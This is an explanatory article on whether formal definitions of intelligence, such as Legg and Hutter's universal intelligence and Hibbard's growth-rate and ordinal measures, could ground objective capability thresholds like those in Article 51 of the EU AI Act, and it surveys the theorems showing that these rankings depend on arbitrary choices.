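# Can a formal definition of intelligence support objective capability thresholds in AI regulation?

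## What an objective capability threshold would require

A capability threshold in AI regulation puts extra legal duties on the developers of models that are more capable than a set level. To write one, legislators have to decide what capability is and how to measure it. So far they have mostly used a proxy, the amount of computation that went into training the model. Theorists have proposed formal definitions of intelligence, which are mathematical rules that score a system without relying on any particular set of test questions. If one of these definitions ranked AI systems the same way no matter who applied it, a legislature could try to base its threshold on that ranking, and companies would find it harder to dismiss the threshold as arbitrary. Whether any definition can support such a threshold depends partly on mathematics and partly on what people mean by "objective".

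### The rule in Article 51

The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. It sets stricter rules for some of these, which it classes as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the companies that provide them must test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

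Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model enters the stricter class if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators may establish with technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models). The second is that the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

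The law presumes that a model meets the first condition, high-impact capabilities, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. The total number used to train a model is its training compute. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may challenge the presumption by arguing that the model still falls short of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply.

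The training compute threshold in the EU AI Act triggers a classification procedure, but the category itself is defined by capability. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and calls for benchmarks to supplement it. The European Union's July 2026 amendments changed dozens of the Act's provisions but left the classification rules in Article 51 as they were.

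*Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, sets no fixed level for high-impact capabilities. It requires only that a model's abilities "match or exceed" those of the leading general-purpose models. A model that is at the frontier in January but well behind by December no longer meets the definition, even though its capabilities haven't changed. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this the "moving target problem", in which newer models push older ones out of the class while the older models' risks and uses stay the same. They also point out that if progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models count as the most advanced.

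The Act also contains no rule for weighing a model's abilities against each other. A new model may be better than every rival at writing software but worse than several of them at chemistry. Whether it matches the frontier then depends on how much each ability counts. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out one way to decide this from benchmark scores.

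*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity of interest with a set value and places whoever surpasses that value under more regulatory scrutiny. Under US banking law, for example, the Federal Reserve more closely supervises banks with $250 billion or more in assets. The 10^25 FLOP line is a threshold by this definition, but the phrase "high-impact capabilities" is not one yet, because it specifies neither a quantity nor a value. A capability threshold would need both, and a formal definition of intelligence is one candidate for the quantity.

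### Three meanings of "objective"

People who want an objective threshold may want any of three things. The least demanding is reproducibility, which means that anyone who follows the procedure gets the same number. A multiple-choice benchmark with a published answer key comes close, and so does a count of training compute if everyone uses the same records and counting rules.

A more demanding requirement is that the result not depend on choices the measurer was free to make differently. Suppose that model X scores 90 in programming and 40 in chemistry, while model Y scores 60 and 65. If the two subjects count equally, X wins by 65 to 62.5. If chemistry counts double, Y wins by about 63 to 57. Both results are reproducible, since anyone can repeat either calculation and get the same answer, but the winner depends on the weights. If Y had beaten X in both subjects, Y would have come first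 under every weighting that gives both subjects some weight. A ranking is observer-independent if it comes out the same whichever admissible choices the measurer makes. Whether a ranking meets this definition therefore depends on which choices are admissible. For example, a measurer allowed to give chemistry zero weight could reverse a ranking that everyone else agrees on.

Third, the measure should capture the property it names. Ranking AI models by file size in bytes would be reproducible and require no weighting, but few people would accept it as a ranking by intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* draws a similar distinction, treating faithfulness to facts and the absence of normative commitments as separate conceptions of objectivity. An earlier version of the entry rated the prospects of a science with no perspective at all, a "view from nowhere",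 as "fairly slim". An observer-independent ranking requires less than that. The people who build it may have purposes and a point of view, so long as the systems rank in the same order whoever measures them.

A formal definition of intelligence is attractive because it seems to offer a reproducible formula, a proof that the measurer's choices do not affect the result, and a concept of intelligence that the formula captures. Each of these needs its own evidence, because a ranking can be proven free of arbitrary choices without being a ranking of intelligence, and a persuasive concept of intelligence may still leave the measurer with choices to make.

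### Orders, scales and cut-off values

Even a perfect ranking contains less information than a threshold may need. Geologists compare the hardness of minerals by seeing which can scratch which. This test puts diamond above quartz and quartz above talc, but it gives no meaning to the claim that one mineral is twice as hard as another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention other methods that put hardness on a scale with meaningful ratios.

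Everyday temperature scales lie in between. The number 90 is twice 45, but 90°F and 45°F convert to 32.2°C and 7.2°C, a ratio of more than four. The ratio between two temperature changes, however, is the same in both scales: if one rise is double another in Fahrenheit, it is also double in Celsius. The encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* uses temperature to illustrate that science has little use for statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale.

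The same thing can happen with AI test scores. For example, the results of three hypothetical models on one exam can be recorded in two ways.

| Model | Answers correct | Correct answers for each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 |
| B | 80% | 4 |
| C | 90% | 9 |

Both columns contain the same information and rank the models in the same order. In percentages, the step from A to B (30 points) is three times the step from B to C (10 points), but in the right-hand column the step from B to C is larger (5 against 3). If a law set its threshold halfway between the lowest and highest scores, B would be above it in percentages, where the threshold would be 70, but below it in the right-hand column, where it would be 5. B's legal duties would therefore depend on which column the law used, even though B's answers are the same in both.

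A law can avoid this by using only the models' ranking. "At least as good as model B" selects B and C in both columns. Here B is a reference model, an existing model whose score is the cut-off value. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is similar, since checking whether a model can "match or exceed" the most advanced ones requires only comparisons of better and worse. Rules such as "within ten points of the frontier" or "twice as capable as last year's best" need a scale on which distances or ratios are meaningful.

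Neither an order nor a scale determines the cut-off value. A builder who knows exactly how hard every mineral is must still decide how hard a floor should be, which depends on who will walk on it. Similarly, even if a correct measure of intelligence could give every AI system an exact score, regulators would still have to decide which score should trigger legal duties.

### Four requirements

For a formal definition of intelligence to justify a legal line, and to do so objectively, four things would have to hold.

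1. One ranking without free choices. The definition puts systems in a single order, and nobody has to pick weights, tests or conventions that could reverse it.

2. Measurability on real systems. Someone can work out the score of an actual model, or at least bound it closely enough to tell which side of the line the model is on.

3. A reason for the cut-off value. There is an argument for this number over one slightly higher or lower.

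4. A link to the harm the law addresses. Systems above the line are more likely to cause that harm, or to cause it more severely, than systems below.

The limit on lead in children's products, an example Bommasani and colleagues cite from another field, shows how the four requirements work in an easy case. US law allows at most 100 parts per million in any part that a child can reach. Products can be ranked by lead content in only one way, a laboratory can measure it, and lead is poisonous. The number is the hardest part to defend, because the harm to a child need not change abruptly at exactly 100 parts per million. Bommasani and colleagues note more generally that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set discrete boundaries.

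Every requirement is harder to meet for AI models. Measurability includes timing. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but evaluation results exist only after the model does, and its effects on society can be known only after release. If a law imposes duties on how a company handles training data, discovering after release that the model crossed the threshold is too late. Outsiders also need some way to check the result. Bommasani and colleagues cite experience in New York suggesting that a rule may achieve little if the regulated companies alone decide whether it covers them.

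Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may have practical reasons for setting a cut-off value, such as sparing small companies a disproportionate burden, giving everyone a clear rule, or directing enforcement to the most likely sources of trouble. They want the law to state such reasons openly and keep them separate from the judgement of which models are dangerous. This answers the third requirement reasonably well, but it does not rely on a theory of intelligence.

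EU law already aims to link capability thresholds to harm. The legislators ask in Recital 111 that thresholds and benchmarks be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities and to large effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale. Hacker and colleagues doubt that danger and capability are so closely linked. They cite image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures, and they note that a frontier model with near-perfect safeguards might pose little systemic risk. If they are right, a threshold based on even a flawless ranking of intelligence would miss some harmful models and capture some that pose little risk.

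A law can be worth having without fully meeting all four requirements. Legislators can choose weights in public, defend them and revise them. The requirements apply in full only to the stronger claim that the threshold follows from what intelligence is.

### The vocabulary of the formal definitions

Many formal definitions describe intelligence as an agent's success in interacting with an environment. The agent is a system that takes actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. For a chess program, the environment is the board and the opponent, each move is an action, the new position is the observation, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

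The definitions also rely on the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite list of rules and never runs out of memory. A universal Turing machine can run any program, including one that simulates an environment. Theorists measure how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. To determine that length, they first have to choose a particular universal machine, called the reference machine.

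Three families of measure build on these ideas. Universal intelligence, proposed by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is an agent's expected reward summed over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Growth-rate measures apply to systems that predict an opponent's next move. They score a predictor by how fast an opponent's running time can grow with the predictor still learning to predict it. Ordinal measures give each system an ordinal number as its score. Ordinal numbers mark positions in a well-ordered sequence that continues past the finite numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers, followed by ω + 1, and so on.

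## What has been proved about the universal intelligence measure

The universal intelligence measure gives simpler environments more weight, because an average over infinitely many environments cannot weight them all equally. The main theorems about the measure concern the choice of these weights.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The weights come from Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string. A string of a trillion 0s has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long record of coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most long strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Environments have a complexity too, since a program can describe each one.

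K depends on the reference machine, much as a program that takes ten characters in one programming language may take fifty in another. The difference is bounded, because any universal machine can run an interpreter, a program that makes it imitate another universal machine. Suppose the shortest interpreter for machine U on machine V is 100 bits long. Adding those 100 bits to the front of any program for U gives a program for V that does the same thing, so no string's complexity on V can exceed its complexity on U by more than 100 bits. The same argument works in the other direction, with an interpreter of some other length. Switching machines therefore changes K by at most a constant, which depends on the two machines but not on the string. This result is called the invariance theorem. A difference of 100 bits is negligible for a string with a complexity of a billion bits.

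### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so one whose shortest program is 3 bits long has a weight of 1/8, and each additional bit halves the weight. The weights add up to no more than 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

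Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that ordinary intelligence tests already reward this preference. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, even though the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. Under the formula, an agent that prefers simple explanations does well in the environments that carry the most weight.

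*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the ground for weighting the environments. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, objects that a shorter program may well be better as an answer, but the programs here serve as questions, and a longer program is a harder question that arguably deserves more weight. He concedes that infinitely many weights can have a finite sum only if they eventually shrink towards zero.

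The formula gives sensible results for some simple cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, and a version that takes the last two steps into account scores higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible score by construction. It uses the formula's weights as its initial probabilities for which environment it is in, updates them as observations arrive, and always picks the action with the highest expected reward.

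### Why the ranking depends on the reference machine

Legg and Hutter include among the measure's good properties that it "does not depend on any subjective criteria". In the same list, they concede that "the relative intelligence of agents can change if we change our reference machine". The two statements are compatible only because they take "objective" to mean that a definition makes no appeal to subjective assessments, such as the opinions of human judges. That is close to reproducibility, the least demanding of the three meanings of "objective". Once someone has fixed the reference machine, every agent has one exact score. But the ranking is not observer-independent, at least if measurers may choose their own machines. Legg and Hutter expected changing the machine to have only a minor effect for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machines are simple.

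A small example shows how a ranking can flip. Suppose only two environments matter. On machine U, the shortest program is 1 bit long for environment 1 and 3 bits long for environment 2, so the weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On machine V the lengths are swapped, and so are the weights.

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score on U | Score on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
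| Agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

Agent 1's score on U, for example, is 0.9/2 + 0.2/8 = 0.475. Agent 1 leads by a wide margin on U and trails by about as much on V, although each agent behaves the same way in both cases.

The invariance theorem holds in this example, with a constant of only 2 bits. But the theorem doesn't keep the ranking from changing, because K is in the formula's exponent. Adding c bits to an environment's complexity divides its weight by 2^c, which is 4 for 2 bits and about 10^30 for 100 bits. Realistic constants are not tiny. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a proposal for an intelligence test, notes that the constant is as large as the code for a machine-to-machine interpreter.

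The theorem does guarantee that a large enough lead survives a change of machine. If switching machines changes K by at most c bits, it changes any agent's score by a factor of at most 2^c, so an agent is certain to stay ahead if its score is more than 4^c times the other's. If c is 2, the score must be more than 16 times as high, whereas Agent 1's score on U is less than twice Agent 2's. If c is 100, it must be about 10^60 times as high. Leads of that size are probably impossible on any ordinary machine, because some very simple environments give every agent the full reward, which sets a minimum for all the scores.

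Prediction is less sensitive to the choice of universal machine. K limits the number of mistakes that an ideal predictor makes on a computable sequence, so a different machine changes that limit by a constant, which becomes negligible as the sequence gets longer. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in this field rely only on theorems that hold for every universal machine. A ranking of agents remains sensitive to the choice because the environments with the shortest programs get the most weight, and a few bits matter most there. Müller makes a similar point in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* about artificial intelligence in general, which often deals with short strings, for which the constants can't be ignored.

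### Hibbard's bias and No Free Lunch results

Hibbard proved that for any computable environment, however complicated, there is a reference machine on which that one environment determines nearly the whole score. The environment doesn't need to have a short program to begin with, as both environments did in the two-agent example.

He starts from an ordinary universal machine and changes how it reads programs. On the new machine, the one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment. Programs that begin with one to n zeros followed by a 1 never halt. If a program begins with n + 1 zeros, the new machine runs the rest as the old machine would, so it is still universal. But the chosen environment now has a complexity of 1 bit and therefore a weight of 1/2. The extra zeros keep the combined weight of all the other environments below 1/2^n. With n = 10, an agent's score is half its reward in the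 chosen environment, plus at most a thousandth.

If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue moves from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top, and any two agents whose expected rewards at chess differ by more than 0.002 are ranked by those rewards. The formula and the set of environments are the same as Legg and Hutter's. Hibbard also observes that on every reference machine, including reasonable ones, a finite number of environments accounts for all but an arbitrarily small part of the score, and the machine determines which environments those are.

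Weighting all environments equally, one possible way to avoid the problem, can give every agent the same score. Equal weights are possible only when there are finitely many environments. Hibbard replaced Turing machines with finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states, and gave equal weight to all those with the same number of states. He also required that an environment never return to a state it has already been in. Under these conditions, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, a random agent and a brilliant one both score 1/2.

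The proof pairs each environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state with another in the set that is identical except that it gives 0 for that action in that state. Neither environment can enter the state twice, so the agent has the same experience in both until it gets there, and is as likely to receive the 1 in one as the 0 in the other. Over the whole set, whatever an agent gains by skill in some environments is therefore offset by what it loses in the environments paired with them.

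This result is related to the No Free Lunch theorem, under which all optimization algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all finite environments. Some critics had cited that theorem as proof that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly replied that it doesn't apply, because their weights are not uniform. But this means that agents' scores differ only because someone has chosen weights that favour some regularities over others. When every environment counts equally, the past carries no information about the future, so there is nothing to learn.

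Hibbard's result depends on the condition about repeated states, which he admits may look artificial. He defends it by arguing from the second law of thermodynamics that some irreversible process is always happening somewhere, so the physical universe never returns to exactly the same state.

Hibbard proposed writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and setting lower and upper limits on program length so that no single environment dominates. He acknowledges that this skews the set towards environments that resemble the physical world. That may be a good idea, but someone still has to choose the language and the limits. The journal version, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011), concludes that the measure is unbiased only if the reference machine is constrained in some way.

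### Leike and Hutter's theorems

Hibbard's machine favours an environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a reference machine can also favour almost any agent and can rank AIXI near the bottom. Hutter, who co-invented the measure, therefore helped to prove the strongest negative results about it.

AIXI uses a reference machine to set its initial probabilities, and the measurer uses one to set the weights. AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if both use the same machine.

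Leike and Hutter's central construction is the dogmatic prior, a set of initial probabilities that locks AIXI into a fixed policy. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. They take any policy that a computer can carry out, good or bad, and define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of possible environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. The result is still a legitimate universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

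As long as an AIXI with this prior follows the policy, the punishing environment and the usual mixture produce the same observations, so it can't learn that it wouldn't be punished for departing from the policy. With ε = 0.01, the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favor of the punishing environment. If AIXI departs from the policy, it gets nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the usual mixture, so its expected reward is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. Following the policy is therefore the best action whenever its expected reward is more than 0.01. By making ε small enough, Leike and Hutter can make AIXI's results match those of the chosen policy as closely as they like.

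A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI score badly. Some computable policies come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. A lookup table of the worst moves for a large enough number of initial steps is sufficient, since rewards in the distant future count for very little. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for such a policy scores almost as low as any agent can when measured with the original reference machine, although it still gets the highest possible score when measured with its own machine.

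It is even easier to leave AIXI unchanged and rig the measure against it. Someone who knows AIXI's first action can define an environment that gives no reward to any agent that starts with that action and full reward to all others, and then give this environment 99% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, as does any other agent certain to start the same way, while any agent certain to start differently scores at least 0.99. A regulator who set a cut-off of 0.5 on this version of the measure would be classifying these agents solely by their first action.

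The dogmatic prior can also favour an agent. If the measure is weighted by the dogmatic prior for some computable policy, the best possible agent does almost exactly what that policy prescribes, so an agent that follows the policy scores within ε of the maximum. Leike and Hutter point out that this is true even of an agent that does nothing.

In the earlier example of models X and Y, a model that was better in both subjects would have come first whatever their weights. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent has this kind of advantage over another when the comparison covers all computable environments. If one agent does better than another somewhere, there is also an environment that leads both to a point where they act differently and then rewards only the second agent's action. Hibbard's construction can give either of these environments nearly all the influence. So for any two agents whose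 results differ in at least one computable environment, there is a reference machine that ranks the first higher and another that ranks the second higher.

Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". This is accurate about the ranking of agents if any universal machine is admissible, although the quantity is exact once the machine is fixed.

### Can anything single out the right machine?

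Nobody proposes to measure AI models with a machine built around chess or opening moves. The theorems would matter less if some principle ruled out such machines and left only those that produce the same ranking.

The obvious way to choose a reference machine is by simplicity. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's complexity, and Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, mentions picking the universal machine with the fewest states. Such a rule would probably exclude Hibbard's own chess machine, which has to contain the rules of chess. But it would still be a convention, because designers can often save states by letting a machine use more symbols, and somebody has to decide which of the two to count. There is also no proof that a good measure of intelligence should favour the environments with short programs on the smallest machine.

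Müller tried to identify the natural universal machines using mathematics alone. He compares two machines, one ordinary and one rigged so that the single bit 0 makes it print a particular string of a million random bits. The probability of getting that string from random input is about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary machine and about 1/2 on the rigged one. Most people would call the rigged machine unnatural, and Müller looked for a formal reason to do so. The rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the rigged one. This suggests that unnatural machines may in general be the ones that are hard to imitate.

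To turn this into a measure, Müller imagined a random walk among all universal machines. At each step the current machine receives a random bit and from then on behaves like some other machine, and the walk moves to that machine. If the walk eventually spent a stable share of its time at each machine, those shares would measure how natural each machine is, without anyone having to choose them. Müller proved that no such stable shares exist. There are endless chains of machines in which each one imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, and a walk that enters such a chain may never come back.

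The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but somebody has to choose the set. Müller also argues that every other attempt must run into a similar difficulty. Systematically relabelling all the outputs of any natural-looking set of machines produces another set that is just as good by every formal criterion but assigns different complexities to the same strings. Any reason to prefer one labelling over another has to come from outside the mathematics.

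Averaging over all universal machines, to avoid singling one out, replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights, one for each machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that the possible averages are exactly the priors that single universal machines already provide. The theorem concerns ideal prediction and not the scoring of agents, but both use the same kind of weights. Young takes this as a partial answer to the search for natural machines: if a class of them has special advantages for prediction, it can't be one that allows arbitrary weights.

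Another possible rule admits only machines that can imitate an agreed standard machine, and be imitated by it, with short interpreters. This limits how much bias anyone can hide in a machine. Leike and Hutter reply that the rule just moves the choice to the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that a limit strict enough to exclude machines like the one behind the dogmatic prior would exclude many harmless ones too. For that machine, the interpreter that recovers the ordinary machine takes only about 7 bits when ε is 0.01. The interpreter in the opposite direction has to describe the policy, the value of ε and the ordinary machine, but it can still be short if the policy is "do nothing".

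Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, propose a further condition on the reference machine. They allow rewards from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward, and every environment has a mirror image with the sign of every reward reversed. Each environment must be exactly as complex on the reference machine as its mirror image. An agent that ignores its rewards then always scores 0, because its gains in one environment are cancelled by its losses in the mirror image. A do-nothing agent can therefore no longer score near the top, as it could in one of the more awkward results of 2015.

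But many universal machines meet the symmetry condition. Alexander and Hutter show that any universal machine becomes symmetric if each program starts with an extra bit that determines whether to reverse the signs of the rewards. With this change, Hibbard's machine would give a weight of 1/4 to the chosen environment and 1/4 to its mirror image, and those two would determine nearly the whole score. An agent would then have to respond to rewards to do well, but it could still get a high score from chess alone.

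Two papers from 2026 suggest using data to settle the choice of reference machine. *Artificiality's First Exam* proposes a large language model as the machine. A language model that always picks its most probable next word, and can write an unlimited amount of text for itself to read, can in principle carry out any computation. What counts as simple would then depend on what the model had learned from its training data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, says that the choice of machine may matter in practice and be more than "a theoretical nuisance". It suggests that the remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train a general predictor on it. Both ideas have the advantage over an arbitrary machine of tying the weights to the actual world, but someone must still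 decide which language model to use or which sources are interesting. If the measure served as a legal threshold, the companies subject to it would have strong reasons to contest that decision.

Alexander and Hutter also offer a different reply, which accepts that the measure depends on the reference machine. They suggest that this could be a feature that reflects the many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wants to measure chess intelligence can pick a machine on which chess environments are easy to program. This is probably the most defensible reading of the theorems, and it makes the measure more flexible. In a law, however, choosing a machine has the same effect as choosing how much programming and chemistry should count. Parliament could write a reference machine into a statute and give reasons for it, and everyone would then use the same definition. But the ranking of AI models would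 still depend on Parliament's choice, so the measure doesn't meet the first of the four requirements, a single ranking without free choices.

### The exact score cannot be computed

Even with an agreed reference machine, regulators could not calculate the measure, because no program can compute K for every string. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that prints a string requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of these keep running without printing anything, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop. Anyone who finds a shorter program learns that K is lower than they thought, but they usually can't be certain that no even shorter one exists.

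Legg and Hutter say that Υ is not computable and that they offer it as a definition, not a practical test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but statisticians can check for many. If the definition listed particular checks instead, people would be tempted to construct sequences that pass them. Researchers can similarly estimate universal intelligence with a finite sample of environments and a computable substitute for K, and some have done so for real programs, but they must then also choose which sample and which substitute to use.

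Even without exact scores, a law would need a way to tell which side of a threshold an agent is on, and Alexander and Hutter show that this can be impossible too. They describe a symmetric reference machine for which no program can determine, for every agent, whether its score is positive or negative. In the environment with the most influence on the score, the agent submits a program, loses about half a point, and gains one point only if the program eventually halts. For a suitably chosen agent, the sign of the score depends on whether its program halts, which no general method can determine. The machine is contrived, but Alexander and Hutter leave open whether any symmetric machine avoids the problem.

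It is also somewhat unclear what the score would apply to. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method, assessed over a whole lifetime of learning. The AI Act's stricter rules apply to trained models, which would have to be compared with an AIXI that had seen the same training data.

Genewein and colleagues use universal intelligence to support a distinction between AI that roughly matches the median human and AI that outperforms large groups of experts. They describe this use as "not literal". They say that because the measure is a continuum, they don't need to define precisely which score separates the two levels, as long as the levels differ significantly. A legal threshold does need a precise score, because it has to settle cases close to the line.

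## What has been proved about growth-rate and ordinal measures

How universal intelligence ranks systems depends on how much weight each environment gets. In 2011, Hibbard proposed a measure that doesn't need such weights. It sorts opponents into nested classes and scores a system by the largest class in which it defeats every opponent, but someone still has to choose how to define the classes.

### Hibbard's prediction game

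Two programs, a predictor and an evader, play an endless series of rounds. In each round, both pick 0 or 1 before seeing the other's pick. The predictor wins the round if the picks match; otherwise the evader does. The predictor "learns" an evader if it wins every round from some point on, however many it loses before that.

Hibbard grades evaders by how fast their running time grows. An evader's running time for n is the largest number of steps it takes on any history of n earlier predictions. A function f majorizes a function g if f(n) is larger than g(n) for every n beyond some point. For example, n² majorizes 100n because it is larger whenever n is above 100. Each function f defines the class of evaders whose running times it majorizes. A faster-growing f gives a larger class.

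The original measure takes its functions from a standard list of the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those a program can compute with loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. The limit for level m is the highest value that any of the first m functions on the list has reached so far. A predictor's score is the highest level at which it learns every evader in the class, or infinity if it does so at all levels.

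Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, describe a strategy that can reach any level. The predictor has a numbered list of all possible programs and a time limit f. After n rounds, it runs the first n programs on the history of the game and rules out any that, within the time limit, give a digit other than the one the evader played. It then copies the first remaining program that answers in time. If the evader is program 500 and runs within the limit, the predictor eventually stops losing, because each of the 499 programs ahead of the evader can cause only one loss before it is ruled out.

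Alexander and Hibbard offer this as one possible measure of intelligence, and note that chess ratings could be used instead. They chose prediction because it seems closely connected to intelligence in general and because it has no ceiling. For any predictor, another learns all the same evaders and at least one more. To score a general AI system, they would order it to act as a predictor and would cut off all its other inputs. They concede that a system could be very intelligent in other ways and still score badly.

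### Scales of growth

The 2021 paper mainly argues that Hibbard had combined two separate ideas. One is to judge a predictor by how fast the running times of the evaders it learns can grow. The other is to measure that growth with a particular list of primitive recursive functions, which the paper calls "somewhat arbitrary". A score of 12 instead of 11 therefore gives little information about how much harder the additional evaders are. Using a different scale of growth would produce a different measure.

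Computer scientists usually describe growth in Big-O notation, which ignores constant factors. A predictor is at level O(n²) if it learns every evader whose running time is eventually at most a constant multiple of n². Such a predictor is also at level O(n), so it has many levels and no single score. The advantage of Big-O notation is that it can make very fine distinctions.

Two other scales number their functions with ordinals. The slow-growing hierarchy starts with the constant 0 and adds 1 at each step. The fast-growing hierarchy starts with n + 1, and each new function applies the previous one n times. Neither rule works for ordinals such as ω, which have no immediate predecessor. For each of these, somebody chooses an increasing sequence of smaller ordinals that approaches it, and the new function's value at n is the value at n of the function numbered by the sequence's nth member.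 For ω, the usual sequence is 0, 1, 2 and so on.

| Ordinal | Slow-growing function | Fast-growing function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | n + 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2n |
| 2 | 2 | n × 2^n |
| ω | n | function number n, applied to n |

The slow-growing hierarchy reaches n² at ω² and n^n at ω^ω. Function 3 in the fast-growing hierarchy already has a value of about 121 million digits at n = 3. Alexander and Hibbard take both hierarchies up to ε₀, the smallest ordinal larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

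The two scales separate different pairs of predictors. Suppose predictor A learns every evader with a running time below n² but misses one that is barely slower, and predictor B does the same for n³. On the slow-growing scale, A scores ω² and B scores ω³. On the fast-growing scale, both score 1, because both learn everything below 2n and neither learns everything below n × 2^n. Conversely, the fast-growing scale separates a predictor that reaches level 4 of the fast-growing hierarchy from one that reaches level 5, but both score infinity on the slow-growing scale, which ends below those levels.

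Building a hierarchy also requires choosing the climbing sequences, and Alexander and Hibbard warn that unusual choices can change the functions drastically. Extending a hierarchy past ε₀ gets harder as the ordinals get larger, and the natural choice of extension becomes less clear.

### Why ordinary numbers are not enough

Alexander and Hibbard turned to ordinals because no way of assigning a real-number growth score to every function from whole numbers to whole numbers can meet two desirable conditions at once. The first is that f scores higher than g whenever f majorizes g. The second is that the scores are unbounded. The proof takes four steps.

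1. Since the scores are unbounded, there is a function f₀ that scores above 0, a function f₁ that scores above 1, a function f₂ that scores above 2, and so on.

2. Define a new function g(n) = f₀(n) + f₁(n) + … + fₙ(n) + 1.

3. Pick any k. Once n is at least k, the sum includes f_k(n), so g(n) is at least f_k(n) + 1. Therefore g majorizes f_k, whichever k we picked.

4. The score of g must then be higher than the score of every f_k, and so higher than every whole number. No real number is.

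In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) gives the example of the running times n, n², n³ and so on. Each grows significantly faster than the one before, and 2^n grows faster than all of them. If each power scores at least one point more than the last, no real number is high enough to be the score for 2^n. Smaller steps would make room for it, but the high powers would then have almost equal scores, and tiny measurement errors would be larger than the differences between them.

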